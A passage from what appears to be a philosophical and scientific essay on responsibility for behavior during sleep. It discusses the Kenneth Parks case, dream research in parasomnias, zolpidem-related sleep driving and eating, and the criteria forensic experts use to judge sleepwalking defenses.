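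Parks's failure to respond to a scream suggests that he couldn't respond to reasons at the time, because he was fond of his mother-in-law and because he changed his behavior a little later, once he understood that he was holding a knife. Ignoring a scream would not be enough to show this by itself, since murderers who are wide awake do it too. Mental Floss reports that Parks's memories began with the sight of his mother-in-law's face, and that he also recalled walking downstairs and noticing in the car that he was holding a knife. He threw it on the floor and drove to the police for help.

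Between these events, the children heard him run up the stairs and go back down, which was the only change of course that anyone witnessed. He might have turned around because of something he recognized as a reason, because he came to a closed door, or because he was starting to wake up. He remembered going downstairs, which slightly favors the last explanation.

A case that Todd and Tognazzini invented helps show why good driving would not make up for the failure in the house. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about your pain. He seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test because he recognizes so many other reasons, yet it seems unfair to blame him for missing one he was unable to see. Todd and Tognazzini suggest also requiring that the person be able to recognize the reason that was actually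 there. Parks would then pass only if he had been able to see that his mother-in-law's suffering was a reason to stop, no matter how many red lights he noticed.

### Reasons inside a dream

A woman told Good Morning America that she woke to find her sleepwalking son screaming, punching her and pulling her hair. He said he was "beating up the bad guy, Mom." George Washington University's *Disorder in the Court #5* explains that violent sleepwalkers typically mistake even close relatives for intruders.

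If the bad guy in the son's dream had surrendered and the son had then stopped punching, the son would have dropped a goal because of a reason against it, but that reason would have existed only in his dream. His mother's pain was a real reason to stop, and he missed it. Tony knows that he is hurting you and cannot see why that matters, whereas the son would presumably have stopped at once if he had known whom he was hitting.

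Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns situations in which there really is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and a surrender that happens only in a dream does not provide such a reason. The son could pass the test only if real reasons sometimes entered his dream and changed what he did. That may be uncommon, since the tones researchers played in Lausanne seldom appeared in what patients reported.

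It is also hard to tell whether a sleeper is responding to a dreamed reason. A mother searching the sheets for her baby might dream that her husband says he has the baby, and then stop. His words might have caused her to stop, or her fear might already have been fading and her brain might have invented the words to fit. With an awake person, an experimenter can supply the reason and see what changes. The same could be tried with the sleeping mother by telling her during the search that the baby is safe in the cot. If she lay down after hearing that, but kept searching when the same voice said something irrelevant, she would probably have understood and responded to a real reason.

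If sleepers respond to reasons in their dreams, philosophers who deny that sleepers act face a problem. Moore could not use the son's unconsciousness to deny that his punches were actions. Bayne would have to decide how much coordination action requires. Bayne's dieter would put down the doughnut if someone told him it was poisonous, whereas the son kept punching while his real mother was in front of him. But if the son would have stopped had the bad guy turned into his mother in the dream, his love for her could still affect what he did. The movements of an anarchic hand show no such connection with what the patient cares about.

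Someone who thinks that sleepwalkers pursue goals without intending anything can reply that only a few invented facts could have led the son to revise his goal. On this view, an intention has to be open to revision by anything the person could normally call to mind, including the fact that he is at home with his mother. This requirement is reasonable, but scripts could not then fully explain the behavior. The man who at age ten threw a butter dish out of the window because he took it for a bomb had presumably never practiced getting rid of bombs. He seems to have worked out what to do from what he believed about the dish.

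The view that sleepwalkers act intentionally explains such cases most easily. On this view, the son's behavior fitted his beliefs but not the real situation, because his beliefs were false. He would therefore have an excuse for hurting his mother, even though he did act. It would count against this explanation if sleepwalkers often kept fighting after the enemy in the dream had gone, since their beliefs would no longer give them a reason to fight.

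Parks might have been responding partly to the real world and partly to a dream, like some of Siclari's patients, who imagined a danger in a room they otherwise saw correctly. If Parks recognized the road and the house but took the people inside for attackers, he could have found his way there and still heard his mother-in-law's screams as a threat. If this is right, he acted intentionally both on the road and in the house. However, very little evidence supports it. He mumbled "I had a dream" at the hospital, but Edwardh explains that he had no memory of dreaming and had thought at the time that he might be in a nightmare from which he would wake.

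## Whether behavior during sleep expresses the person's attitudes

An intentional act need not express the person's feelings about whoever it affects. If Kenneth Parks took his parents-in-law for attackers, for example, he may have stabbed his mother-in-law intentionally without bearing her any ill will.

An attitude can cause something that does not express it. Worry about an exam might give a student a rash and also lead her to check her alarm clock six times. Only checking the clock expresses the worry, because it is a sensible thing to do if you are afraid of oversleeping. A sleepwalker's worries and affections could influence an episode in either way.

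### The argument from character

Parks had no history of violence and got on well with his wife's parents, so one possible reason to excuse him is that the attack was out of character. Levy and Bayne consider a more general idea, taken from Lawrie Reznek's work on the insanity defense, that people are responsible for an act to the extent that it reflects their character. This would explain why a fraud planned over several weeks seems worse than one committed on impulse.

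Levy and Bayne first object that people can be wrong about their own characters. Janice, who ran toward a cry for help in a dark alley, might say that she wasn't herself. But perhaps she is braver than she thinks and could learn this from her own behavior. They are unsure how far to take this, because if Janice killed someone in a dream, it would be odd for her to conclude that she has a violent streak.

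Levy and Bayne's other objection is that we would still excuse Parks if he had been a violent man, as long as he really was sleepwalking. So the excuse cannot be that the attack was out of character. They suggest that character matters mainly as evidence of control. When a gentle man attacks people he is fond of, his usual decision-making is probably not governing what he does. Character still matters to some extent in their final account, because the control they think Parks lacked is the kind that lets a person's own values shape their behavior.

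This argument is convincing about blame, but an act can express an attitude even if the person is not to blame for it. A man waking from anesthesia might tell a nurse that he despises his brother. He may be revealing what he really thinks, though it would be unfair to blame him for saying it. Similarly, a violent man might express his violence while sleepwalking and still deserve to be excused.

### Levy's thesis and its critics

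Levy (2014), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, argues that an act expresses who someone is as a moral agent only if they are conscious of the facts that give the act its moral significance. He reasons that only conscious information can interact with the rest of what a person believes and cares about. On his view, the stabbing did not express Parks's values, because Parks was unaware that he was attacking an innocent person. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It treats sleepwalking as intentional in a weak, unconscious sense, but denies that it is action in the full sense, because the sleepwalker pursues one aim without considering their other values.

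On Levy's view, people can be responsible for their behavior without knowing what caused it. Caruso describes an experiment in which people played a money game more selfishly when there was a briefcase on the table, without realizing it had affected them. Levy would still hold them responsible because they could tell that they were being selfish. Caruso disagrees because he thinks they probably had a more flattering account of what they were doing. For Levy, then, Parks is excused because he did not know whom he was stabbing, and it would not matter whether he knew what had sent him to the house.

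The thesis is harder to accept in some waking cases. Caruso also describes a study in which people compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They preferred the man whichever he was, and apparently adjusted their view of the job's requirements to match. Levy excuses them because they were aware only of the respectable reason they had given themselves. Many people would say their choice expressed sexism precisely because they did not notice it.

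Several philosophers defend that reaction. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he could not say so. Angela Smith begins with a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. What we notice and remember often depends on what we care about, so the friend may reasonably feel hurt. George Sher goes further, since he thinks people can be responsible for a wrong they were unaware of if it results from the same physical and psychological states that sustain their ordinary rational activity. One of his examples is a woman who loves her dog but forgets it in a hot car while dealing with a crisis at her children's school.

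Arpaly and Smith could still excuse Parks. Huck knows that the person on the raft is Jim, and someone who forgets a birthday could have remembered it, but Parks may have been unable to recognize his mother-in-law at all. Failing to recognize someone because you are asleep does not show that you care too little about them. Sher's view is less favorable to Parks, because his driving skill and his knowledge of the route were among the states that supported his waking life. Those states explain how he reached the house, but it is much less clear that they explain the stabbing.

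### Ken Parks and Sam Parks

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci agree that Parks showed no ill will, but they think his wife's family could reasonably resent him a little. They call this "marginal responsibility," extending the philosopher David Shoemaker's argument that some reactions to a person can be fair when others are not. For example, he thinks it is unfair to criticize a psychopath for poor moral judgment if he lacks the capacity to judge morally, but fair to react to his cruelty.

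According to Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci, ordinary blame requires that the person was a full member of the moral community at the time, that the act was something they did, and that it caused the harm in the right way. They think Parks's case fully meets only the last condition. But he was a sane adult before and after the episode and could understand what he had done. They conclude that strangers should not blame him, but that the family may expect him to apologize and try to make up for it.

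Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci distinguish this from mere bad luck by inventing a man called Sam Parks. Sam starts to sleepwalk because he is exhausted from days of work and travel in hot weather. He goes out through an open door, wanders aimlessly around the block, and bumps into an elderly passer-by, who falls, hits her head and dies. They think her relatives would have less reason to resent Sam than the Woods family has to resent Ken. Ken's episode came partly from his dread of discussing his debts with his wife's parents, and they think he very likely went to that house because of what he wanted and feared from them.

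But the two stories differ in too many ways to show that Ken's worries make the difference, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Suppose Sam had started to sleepwalk because of his debts instead of the heat. He would still only have bumped into a stranger, and her relatives would hardly have more reason to resent him. Now suppose Ken had driven to the house, sat down at the kitchen table and begun to explain about the money. That would have expressed his worry, because a man might do that if he dreaded a conversation and wanted it over with. The actual drive might have expressed the same worry, if that is why he went.

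The stabbing is different, because Ken's nervousness about confessing to his mother-in-law gave him no reason to kill her. Killing her would make sense if he had hated her or wanted to silence her, but there is no evidence of either. So his worries may have influenced where he was when he became violent, without the violence expressing them.

Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci could accept this, since they think people can have to answer for acts that reveal no bad attitude. But then it is unclear why Ken's worries should count against him. They say the worries make it harder for his victims to see the attack as random, which is probably true but does not give the victims a reason for resentment. We can also expect more than sorrow from Parks without holding him even marginally responsible. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect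 that driver to feel worse than a bystander and to want to do something for the family, although Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci classify his role as purely causal.

### Stress and the themes of sleepwalkers' dreams

Other sleepwalkers besides Ken Parks have episodes that seem connected with worries. Hrozanova and colleagues cite a study in which two thirds of the patients who knew of any triggers named stress. The review *Sexsomnia* reports that 30 of 56 patients with that condition also named stress, while only six mentioned relationship difficulties. These are patients' own explanations, and Hrozanova and colleagues note that systematic studies of cause and effect are lacking. Mainieri, Belingheri and colleagues point out in *Stress in adult DoA* that episodes may also cause stress.

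Even if stress brings on episodes, it may do so simply by disturbing deep sleep. The triggers in Longe and colleagues' review include arguments and psychological trauma, but also alcohol, lack of sleep, asthma and the movements of a pet. An episode set off by a pet's movements does not express the sleeper's feelings about the pet. Stress could likewise cause an episode that expresses no attitude, just as worry about an exam can cause a rash.

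Patients' experiences are better evidence. In one study that Longe and colleagues reviewed, 89 of 106 dream-like experiences involved apprehension, and in another, 68 of 74 involved a threat. Some threats were to people the patient loved. One patient attacked people trying to kidnap the patient's sons, and another kept finding a baby trapped under the sheets, the furniture or her husband's body.

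A parent who fights off imagined kidnappers while asleep may well be expressing love for their children. If a blow lands on the parent's spouse, that does not show that the parent resents the spouse. Levy could agree, because the parent's love affects how they respond to the scene they are conscious of, and the spouse's being in the way does not affect that response. But such episodes reveal little about any particular parent, since nearly all parents would fight a kidnapper.

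Guilt would be a more revealing theme, especially in a case like Parks's, where the sleepwalker had stolen money. Longe and colleagues do not report guilt, but this means little because they sorted emotions only into anger, apprehension, sadness, confusion and happiness.

### Violent dreams and mild temperaments

Levy and Bayne open their paper with Plato's remark that even good men have "a lawless, wild-beast nature, which peers out in sleep." If he was right, people who are violent in their sleep might be expressing aggression they hide during the day. RBD is a good place to look for such aggression because patients often report violent dreams.

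In 2005, researchers asked 49 patients with REM sleep behavior disorder and 71 people of similar age and sex to recall recent dreams. Forty-one patients and 35 of the others described a total of 167 dreams. At least one act of aggression occurred in 66 percent of the patients' dreams, compared with 15 percent of the others'. Yet the two groups had similar total scores on a questionnaire about daytime aggression, and the patients scored lower on physical aggression (16.5 against 20.4). Fasiello, Scarpelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dreaming in Parasomnias*, add that the patients with more aggressive dreams tended to report less hostility.

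Plato's supporters could reply that a questionnaire cannot detect aggression that people hide from themselves, and they might even take the link between violent dreams and low hostility as a sign of suppression. But much of the violence in these dreams is defensive. Fasiello and colleagues describe a series of patients in which 87 percent of the reported dream themes were defense against people or animals, and only 2 percent were aggression by the dreamer. The 2005 study did find that patients were the aggressor more often than other people were, but the researchers did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made. In *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia*, the dreamer was never the aggressor in either RBD or disorders of arousal, but only six of the dreams contained any aggression.

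Later studies also cast doubt on whether people with RBD have unusually violent dreams in general. *Challenging the myth of REM sleep behavior disorder* (D'Agostino, Manni and colleagues, 2012) compared 77 dreams from 12 patients with 52 from 12 other people and found no significant difference. Over 80 percent of the patients were on treatment, which might have calmed their dreams. *Aggressiveness in the dreams of drug-naïve and clonazepam-treated patients* (Cavallotti, Stein and colleagues, 2022) included 11 untreated patients as well as 13 who took clonazepam. Both groups kept diaries for three weeks, and neither had more threatening dreams than 12 healthy people. Aggression was more common only in the dreams that patients acted out.

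Intense dreams seem more likely than others to cause movement despite what remains of the paralysis of REM sleep. A wife who sees her husband punch the air every week is therefore seeing an unrepresentative sample of his dreams, which is a poor guide even to what he is like in them.

The most recent comparison, *Dream Recall, Nightmares, and Aggression-Related Dream Content* (2025), found more aggression in dreams that patients reported after nights in a laboratory, but it describes this result as inconclusive. Only 28 of the 102 patients supplied dreams, 36 in all, and the healthy volunteers were on average more than 30 years younger than the patients. The paper leaves any connection with waking traits to future research.

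Disease may explain some of the patients' mildness during the day. D'Agostino and colleagues found that patients were more passive than other people when awake, and suggest that this could be an early sign of the apathy that often accompanies degenerative brain disease. Bugalho, Magriço and Mendes Ferreira note that earlier research on such diseases linked aggressive dreams to cognitive problems. If the disease makes people calmer by day and also affects their dreams, neither the calm nor the dreams are a good guide to their earlier character.

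### Blame for what people do in dreams

In the *Confessions*, Augustine worried about sexual dreams that he would have resisted when awake. He concluded that he had not done these things himself, though he regretted that they had somehow been done in him. Levy and Bayne think he was right that people cannot sin in dreams. But Augustine wrote that he often resisted temptation in his sleep because he remembered his resolutions. If he deserved credit for that, he would seem to deserve blame for giving in. Cowan mentions Gareth Matthews's interpretation, on which Augustine's views imply that people are responsible for what they do in dreams.

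Cowan himself argues only that if people sometimes really decide and intend things in dreams, they are sometimes responsible for those decisions and intentions, even after waking. Ernest Sosa and Jonathan Ichikawa accept a similar conditional, but they treat the implausibility of blaming people for their dreams as a reason to think we only imagine our dreams.

Cowan first argues that some dreamers are competent enough to be responsible. A frontal area that helps people plan and control themselves is less active in REM sleep, but he points out that the drop in activity varies and that another frontal area, which helps people judge what matters, stays active. He also cites a woman who dreamed that her friends had agreed to kill a noisy acquaintance for her. Later in the dream she felt bad, decided it was wrong and resolved to take the blame. Cowan's best candidates are false awakenings, in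 which people dream that they have woken up and go about their usual business with their usual motives.

A dreamer who is not competent might still be indirectly responsible. Cowan compares two married men. One gets drunk for fun and then cheats on his wife. The other goes back to sleep to re-enter a dream in which he cheats. Cowan thinks that if the drunk man is to blame for cheating, the dreamer may be too.

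Cowan argues that dreamers are not always excused by not knowing that they are dreaming, because ignorance excuses people only if they would have acted differently had they known the truth. A man who dreams of cheating, and would cheat in waking life if he had the chance, does not have this excuse.

However, the fact that the man would cheat when awake does not show that his dream expressed his willingness to cheat. He might have had the dream only because he watched a film about an affair, and a faithful husband might have had the same dream for the same reason. If we blame the first man more, we seem to be blaming him for a willingness he had before he fell asleep. Cowan could cite evidence that dreams tend to reflect people's waking concerns, but that general tendency cannot show what caused this man's dream.

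Cowan's test clearly excuses a man with RBD who hits his wife while dreaming that he is defending her, since he would not have hit her if he had known where he was. But if he has done it before and insists on sharing a bed without taking precautions, he may be to blame for injuring her again, whatever he was dreaming.

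## Driving and eating after taking zolpidem

Zolpidem is a sleeping pill best known as Ambien. Occasionally, people who take it get up in the night and cook, eat, phone someone or drive, and remember none of it in the morning. *Hypnosedative-induced complex behaviours* reviews 17 published cases involving zolpidem and closely related drugs, 15 of which involved zolpidem. Some of those patients had gone shopping or held conversations. The woman in Levy's book who emailed dinner invitations in the night had also taken zolpidem.

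Zolpidem blocks memory, so some people who drove or ate after taking it may have been awake and known what they were doing. If others were unaware, their cases would give philosophers more examples of complicated behavior without awareness, so they could rely less on the case of Kenneth Parks.

### How zolpidem affects sleep and memory

Brain cells inhibit one another mainly by releasing a chemical called GABA. When GABA binds to a GABA-A receptor on a cell, it opens a channel that makes the cell less likely to fire. Zolpidem binds to a different site on the same receptor and strengthens GABA's effect. Benzodiazepines, an older group of sedatives, use that site too, but most act on several subtypes of the receptor. *Insomnia in seasonal affective disorder* reports that zolpidem binds ten times more strongly to the alpha-1 subtype than to alpha-2 and alpha-3, and does not act on alpha-5. The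 alpha-1 subtype contributes most to sedation and amnesia, and other subtypes to muscle relaxation.

The way zolpidem acts may help to explain why people who take it get out of bed. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, the drug preserves deep NREM sleep, where sleepwalking usually starts, and relaxes the muscles less than benzodiazepines do. A person who partly wakes can therefore still stand up. Shimoda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Related Eating Disorder among Japanese Psychiatric Outpatients Receiving Ultra-Short-Acting Benzodiazepine Receptor Agonists*, add that the level of the drug in the blood falls during the night. They think a person may then partly wake while enough remains to suppress the frontal networks that control behavior.

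Zolpidem interferes with storing new memories, and it can do this in people who are fully awake as well as in those partially aroused from sleep. Someone who takes a pill and stays up to watch television might make a sandwich and not remember doing so in the morning.

Nobody has shown that this explanation is complete. *Fast-Acting Sublingual Zolpidem for Middle-of-the-Night Wakefulness* calls an explanation based on GABA and memory inadequate. Olson (2008), in *Hypnotic hazards*, argued that nothing known about the drug's pharmacology suggested it would start sleepwalking, and that no laboratory study had shown any drug to do so. Olson also noted that triazolam, a benzodiazepine, had caused very similar amnesia and bizarre behavior. Triazolam acts on all the main subtypes about equally, so zolpidem's preference for alpha-1 cannot be the full explanation.

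### The 2019 warning

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on zolpidem and two related drugs, eszopiclone and zaleplon. It also told doctors not to prescribe them to anyone who had already had an episode of complex sleep behavior on one of them. The agency had found 66 cases of serious injury or death since 1992, 20 of them fatal. It found 62 of the cases in its database of reported side effects and four in medical journals. They included 22 falls with serious injuries, six fatal falls, four fatal car crashes, five cases of hypothermia, three gunshot wounds, one homicide, five suicide attempts and four apparent suicides.

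Sixty-one of the 66 people (92 percent) had taken zolpidem. Zolpidem also made up about 89 percent of US prescriptions for the three drugs in 2018, so the figures do not show that it is more dangerous than the other two.

The figures also don't measure how often these episodes happen. About 5.1 million Americans received a zolpidem prescription in 2018 alone, but doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows what fraction of cases they report. The FDA counted only cases with serious harm, which leaves out people who ate during the night without serious harm. The reports are also weak evidence that the person was asleep. Nobody could interview the people who died, and survivors usually remembered nothing, which could mean either that they were sleepwalking or that they were awake and later forgot.

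Some pharmacists want regulators to go further. In *Re-evaluating the Safety of Zolpidem*, Babaeian and Ayazkhoo (2025) question whether doctors should still be able to prescribe the drug to outpatients. They are concerned about dependence and criminal misuse as well as behavior during sleep.

### How often it happens, and to whom

Clinical trials rarely detect these episodes. *Adverse events of pharmacological interventions for insomnia disorder in adults*, published in 2025, pooled 102 trials with 35,700 participants and linked zolpidem to sleepiness, dizziness, headache, nausea and anxiety, but to no other side effects. Olson notes that trials are unlikely to reveal a problem that affects fewer than 1 percent of patients. Participants who forget an episode will not report it unless someone else saw them.

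Researchers who ask patients directly about the episodes find many more. Hwang, Ni and colleagues (2010), in *Risk Predictors for Hypnosedative-Related Complex Sleep Behaviors*, questioned 125 psychiatric outpatients in Taiwan who took sleeping pills, and telephoned the people they lived with to check their answers. Nineteen had walked, eaten or done something else complicated at night without remembering it. All were among the 67 patients who took zolpidem, 28 percent of that group. Shimoda and colleagues asked about only a few behaviors and found sleep-related eating in 12 of 75 patients on zolpidem (16 percent), compared with 2 of 82 on similar drugs.

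Both figures are probably much too high for ordinary users, because the patients had psychiatric or sleep disorders and most took other drugs as well. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier research on Chinese psychiatric outpatients that put the figure for zolpidem at no more than 5 percent. There is no good estimate for people who take an occasional pill for insomnia.

The evidence on dose is more consistent. In the Taiwanese study, 11 of the 15 patients who took more than 10 mg a day had episodes, compared with 8 of the 52 who took 10 mg or less. Shimoda and colleagues found sleep-related eating in 10 of 48 patients on the maximum recommended dose of their drug and in 4 of 109 on lower doses. But low doses are not safe for everyone. *Current evidence and future perspectives in the exploration of sleep-related eating disorder* describes a 46-year-old woman who began to eat at night, without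 remembering it, three weeks after starting 6.25 mg of slow-release zolpidem.

Alcohol strengthens both the sedation and the amnesia, and Olson notes that many people in published reports had been drinking or had taken several drugs. But the FDA also received reports about people who had taken nothing else. We can't tell from the Taiwanese study how much alcohol adds, because only two of the zolpidem users said they drank with their pills.

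A history of sleepwalking seems to matter less than expected. More than four in five adult sleepwalkers also sleepwalked as children, but only one of the 19 affected patients in Taiwan had. Five had had rare episodes before they took zolpidem, and these became more frequent and severe on the drug. Hwang and colleagues conclude that zolpidem can cause episodes in people with no inherited tendency to sleepwalk. But many of the 19 may not have been sleepwalking at all. Sixteen did not usually go to bed straight after taking the pill, so they could have done things while awake and forgotten them. Most of the unaffected zolpidem users also stayed up, though, and staying up did not predict episodes once the researchers took dose into account.

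### Whether sleep drivers are asleep

Driving is the behavior that divides experts most. Mark Pressman, who reviewed cases of violence during disorders of arousal, asked in 2011 whether people who drive after taking these drugs are sleepwalking or have misused the drug. In a later summary, Pressman's *Sleep Driving*, he argues that most of the drivers look like people impaired by a sedative. Few of the published cases include any history of sleepwalking. Many drivers had more of the drug in their blood than a normal dose produces, had not stayed in bed long enough, or had combined it with alcohol. He also thinks that police officers' descriptions of a driver can help to separate the two conditions:

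| | Sleepwalking | Impaired waking behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Stands and walks without difficulty | Often cannot stand up or keep their balance |
| Conversation | Generally cannot follow questions | Understands and answers questions, though at a low level |
| Police requests | Cannot produce a license or perform a sobriety test | Can respond to such requests |
| Use of the drug | Took it as prescribed, slept, then woke suddenly | Took too much, took it at the wrong time, or mixed it with other sedatives |

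Poor balance is good evidence that the drug is still active, but a sleepwalker with zolpidem in their blood might stagger too. Conversation is better evidence that someone is awake, but it shows only that they were awake when the officer spoke to them, and flashing lights and a knock on the window might have woken them. Pressman accepts that an episode may begin as sleepwalking in someone who took the pill correctly, and that the person may wake minutes later, still heavily sedated. An officer who arrives at that point would see all the signs of impaired waking behavior.

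Olson similarly thinks that driving while awake and then forgetting it is far more likely than sleep driving, and that it accounts for the great majority of American reports involving zolpidem. No brain recording showed that any of the drivers had been asleep, and the few carefully studied cases of sleep driving involved people with well-documented sleepwalking. Extreme tiredness can have a similar effect without any drug. People normally forget the last five to ten minutes before they fall asleep, so someone who keeps nodding off for a few seconds can forget long stretches in which they did complicated things.

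Olson also argues, less convincingly, that sleepwalkers can do only what needs no input from the cortex, so purposeful or adaptive behavior is unlikely to be sleepwalking. But later recordings showed that the motor cortex is often active during episodes, and some patients in Lausanne searched their beds for something. The argument also can't show whether sleepwalkers act purposefully, because it rules out most purposeful behavior from the start.

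The evidence also suggests that zolpidem does more than erase memories. In the Taiwanese study, the episodes always stopped when patients stopped taking the drug. If they had only been forgetting ordinary trips to the kitchen, they should have kept making the trips and begun to remember them. *Current evidence and future perspectives in the exploration of sleep-related eating disorder* describes a 71-year-old man with restless legs, which give people an uncomfortable urge to move. On zolpidem, he opened windows, left the house and ate at night, and remembered none of it. When he stopped taking the drug, his legs were as restless as before, but he no longer ate at night.

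So zolpidem probably changes what people do as well as what they remember. This does not show that they are asleep, since alcohol also makes people do things they otherwise would not and then forget them. *Cryptic Restlessness and Sleepwalking* (2016) suggests that restless people are particularly at risk because zolpidem suppresses brain regions needed for memory and self-control. A restless person may have a good reason to get up and walk about, even if they cannot recall it the next day.

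The case for partial sleep is stronger for eating than for driving, because researchers can put food beside a bed in a laboratory. Shimoda and colleagues report that recordings of sleep-related eating typically show features of both sleep and wakefulness, but this describes the disorder in general. Their own patients only answered a questionnaire, which asked whether they had found evidence of eating that they did not remember. Someone who had eaten while awake and forgotten could also say yes. Olson raises a related doubt about an Australian bulletin that described patients with uncontrollable urges to eat while asleep, asking how they knew about the urges if they were asleep.

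### What a forgotten drive can show

Suppose a man takes two zolpidem pills, stays up, runs out of cigarettes and drives to a gas station to buy some. He knows where he is going and why. In the morning he finds a new packet on the table and doesn't remember the trip. On the standard theory he drove there intentionally, because his desire for cigarettes and his belief about where to get them caused the drive in the ordinary way. Forgetting the drive afterwards doesn't change what caused it.

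His case therefore cannot show that people act without consciousness. Nor does it support the view that sleepwalkers act intentionally, since nobody doubts that people act intentionally when awake. His sincere report that he has no memory of the trip is not enough to count him as a sleepwalker.

The same doubt applies to the woman who sent the emails. If she was asleep, Levy would have difficulty explaining her invitations by action scripts. But the drug she took is known to cause amnesia, so she may have been awake and failed to store the memory, which would leave Levy with nothing to explain. Her case is therefore a poor test of his account.

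A person can be awake and still not understand what is going on. Six of the 19 affected patients in Taiwan both hallucinated and ate at night, and visual hallucinations were the most common unusual reaction to zolpidem that Australians reported. A woman who hallucinates an intruder in her kitchen and drives away in terror is driving intentionally. A heavily sedated driver may also be unable to judge whether driving is a good idea, as drunk drivers often are, but poor judgment does not make the drive unintentional.

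Pressman's signs are evidence about intention as well as wakefulness. If a driver can tell an officer that she is going to her sister's house, she can call her goal to mind. This is the test that distinguished the commuter's intention from the goal of an action script. A driver who stares ahead and cannot answer might still have an intention, but we would have much less reason to think so.

Whether such drivers are to blame is a separate question, which may depend on whether anyone had warned them about the drug. McMahon (2016), in *Zolpidem, Complex Sleep-Related Behaviour and Volition*, reports that Australian courts have responded in different ways to defendants who claim they acted involuntarily after taking the drug.

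The hardest cases are those in which sleepwalking turns into waking behavior partway through. In a hypothetical case, a woman takes her pill correctly, gets up two hours later in a partial arousal and drives off. At a junction she wakes up, still drugged, sees that she is on the road to her office and turns back. She drives home intentionally, whether or not the first part of the trip was intentional, and in the morning she remembers neither part. A neighbor who talked to her as she parked might reasonably conclude that she had been awake the whole time, and she could not correct him from memory.

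## How forensic experts judge whether someone was aware

When someone claims to have committed a violent act while asleep, the court usually asks a sleep specialist or psychiatrist whether that is plausible. The defendant typically remembers little or nothing, and the only witness may be the victim, who is sometimes dead. The expert therefore has to infer the defendant's state of mind from what they did that night and how they usually sleep.

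Courts face a harder question than doctors in a clinic. Pressman (2023), in *Forensic Evaluation of a Single Episode of a Disorder of Arousal*, explains that doctors can look for a pattern across many episodes to decide whether a patient has a disorder. A court has to decide what happened in one episode, and even a man who sleepwalks every week may have been awake when he hit someone.

### History, timing and triggers

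A history of sleepwalking makes the claim more plausible, because the condition runs in families and often starts in childhood. Popat and Winslade report that having a parent, sibling or child who sleepwalks makes a person ten times as likely to sleepwalk. But a history shows only a tendency. Some sleepwalkers go for years between episodes, and they could attack someone while awake during that time. Courts also learn about earlier episodes mostly from relatives and partners, who may want to protect the defendant. Colin Shapiro and colleagues, in *Sexsomnia* (2026), suggest that confirmation from other partners may be more valuable than confirmation from a current partner. The lack of a history doesn't rule out sleepwalking either. The review *Violent behavior during sleep (VBS)* describes 63 adult sleepwalkers, 27 percent of whom had started as adults.

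Experts also ask how long the defendant had been asleep. Episodes arise mainly from deep sleep, and medical texts often place them one to three hours after a person falls asleep, so an attack soon after bedtime looks suspicious. However, in *Latency To N3 Interruption In Arousal Disorders* (2024), Perretti, Gales and colleagues recorded 163 adult patients, half of whom had their first episode of complex movement within an hour of falling asleep. The earliest came 25 minutes after the lights went out. Pressman's *Response to Letter to Editor of Perretti et al* (2023) discusses data from another 258 patients, some of whom reached deep sleep within 5 to 10 minutes. Timing therefore rules out few claims, and it is also hard to establish because usually nobody knows exactly when the defendant fell asleep.

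Some triggers, such as lack of sleep, stress and fever, can deepen sleep or make it harder to wake fully, and others, such as a noise or a touch, can then set off an episode. But tired and stressed people also become violent while awake, and the prosecution may see a motive in the debt or quarrel that the defense calls a trigger. Experts disagree most about alcohol. Pressman says there is no empirical evidence that it triggers sleepwalking, and the standard diagnostic manual advises against diagnosing a disorder of arousal in someone who is drunk. Popat and Winslade accept alcohol as a trigger, and Shapiro and colleagues want experts to examine the circumstances before ruling anything out.

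### Motive, planning and concealment

Violent sleepwalkers usually seem to react to whoever is close to them, so signs of a plan suggest that the defendant was awake. Pressman describes an army captain who arrived at a friend's house late at night, dressed in black, and asked to borrow a hammer. The captain then asked for a screwdriver, and attacked with the hammer when the friend turned around to get it. When the friend ran away, the captain followed him. The court convicted the captain.

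The absence of a motive is weaker evidence than a plan. People who are awake sometimes attack others for no reason anyone can discover. Since sleepwalkers mostly hurt people they live with, an investigator who looks for old quarrels will often find some, even if the quarrels had nothing to do with the attack.

What someone does after an attack doesn't settle whether they were aware during it. Hiding the weapon suggests that they know they have done something wrong, but they may have understood this only after the attack. A sleepwalker who wakes up holding a bloody knife may panic and hide it. Someone who goes straight to the police, as Kenneth Parks did, seems to have nothing to hide, but a killer who was awake may also confess out of remorse.

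Courts do not always treat cleaning up as proof of awareness. A British man killed his father after they had both been drinking heavily. He attacked him at least four times during the night, answered the door when his father rang the bell, and tried to mop up the blood. Pressman thinks a sleepwalker could not have known what the doorbell meant or recognized the blood. The court still accepted a defense of automatism and sent the man to a hospital.

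### Confusion, pain and amnesia

People who wake from deep sleep are often disoriented for several minutes, so experts ask how the defendant behaved after the act. Confusion supports the claim to have been asleep, but someone who has just killed a relative while awake may also be confused from shock. Police often arrive too late to see the first few minutes, when the difference would be clearest.

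Many sleepwalkers do not feel their injuries. *Violent behavior during sleep (VBS)* cites a study of 47 sleepwalkers who had been violent at least once, 79 percent of whom had felt no pain during episodes. Few defendants would think to fake this. But about a fifth of the sleepwalkers did feel pain, and people who are awake sometimes do not notice a serious wound in a fight.

Amnesia is probably the weakest of the usual criteria, since anyone can claim it. Pressman cites reports in which 10 to 70 percent of homicide defendants said they had forgotten some or all of the events. Psychologists have tests for faked memory loss, but according to Pressman nobody has adapted them for sleepwalkers. Complete amnesia is also not typical of adult sleepwalkers, since 54 percent of the group of 63 partly remembered their episodes. A real sleepwalker who remembers part of an episode may therefore seem less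 convincing than someone who falsely claims to remember nothing.

### Parks and Falater

Parks met nearly all of these criteria. As a child he had almost gone out of a sixth-floor window in his sleep, and ten close relatives had parasomnias. He was badly short of sleep, had played rugby on a hot afternoon hours before, and had just told his wife about his gambling debts. His wife testified that he had no motive to hurt her parents.

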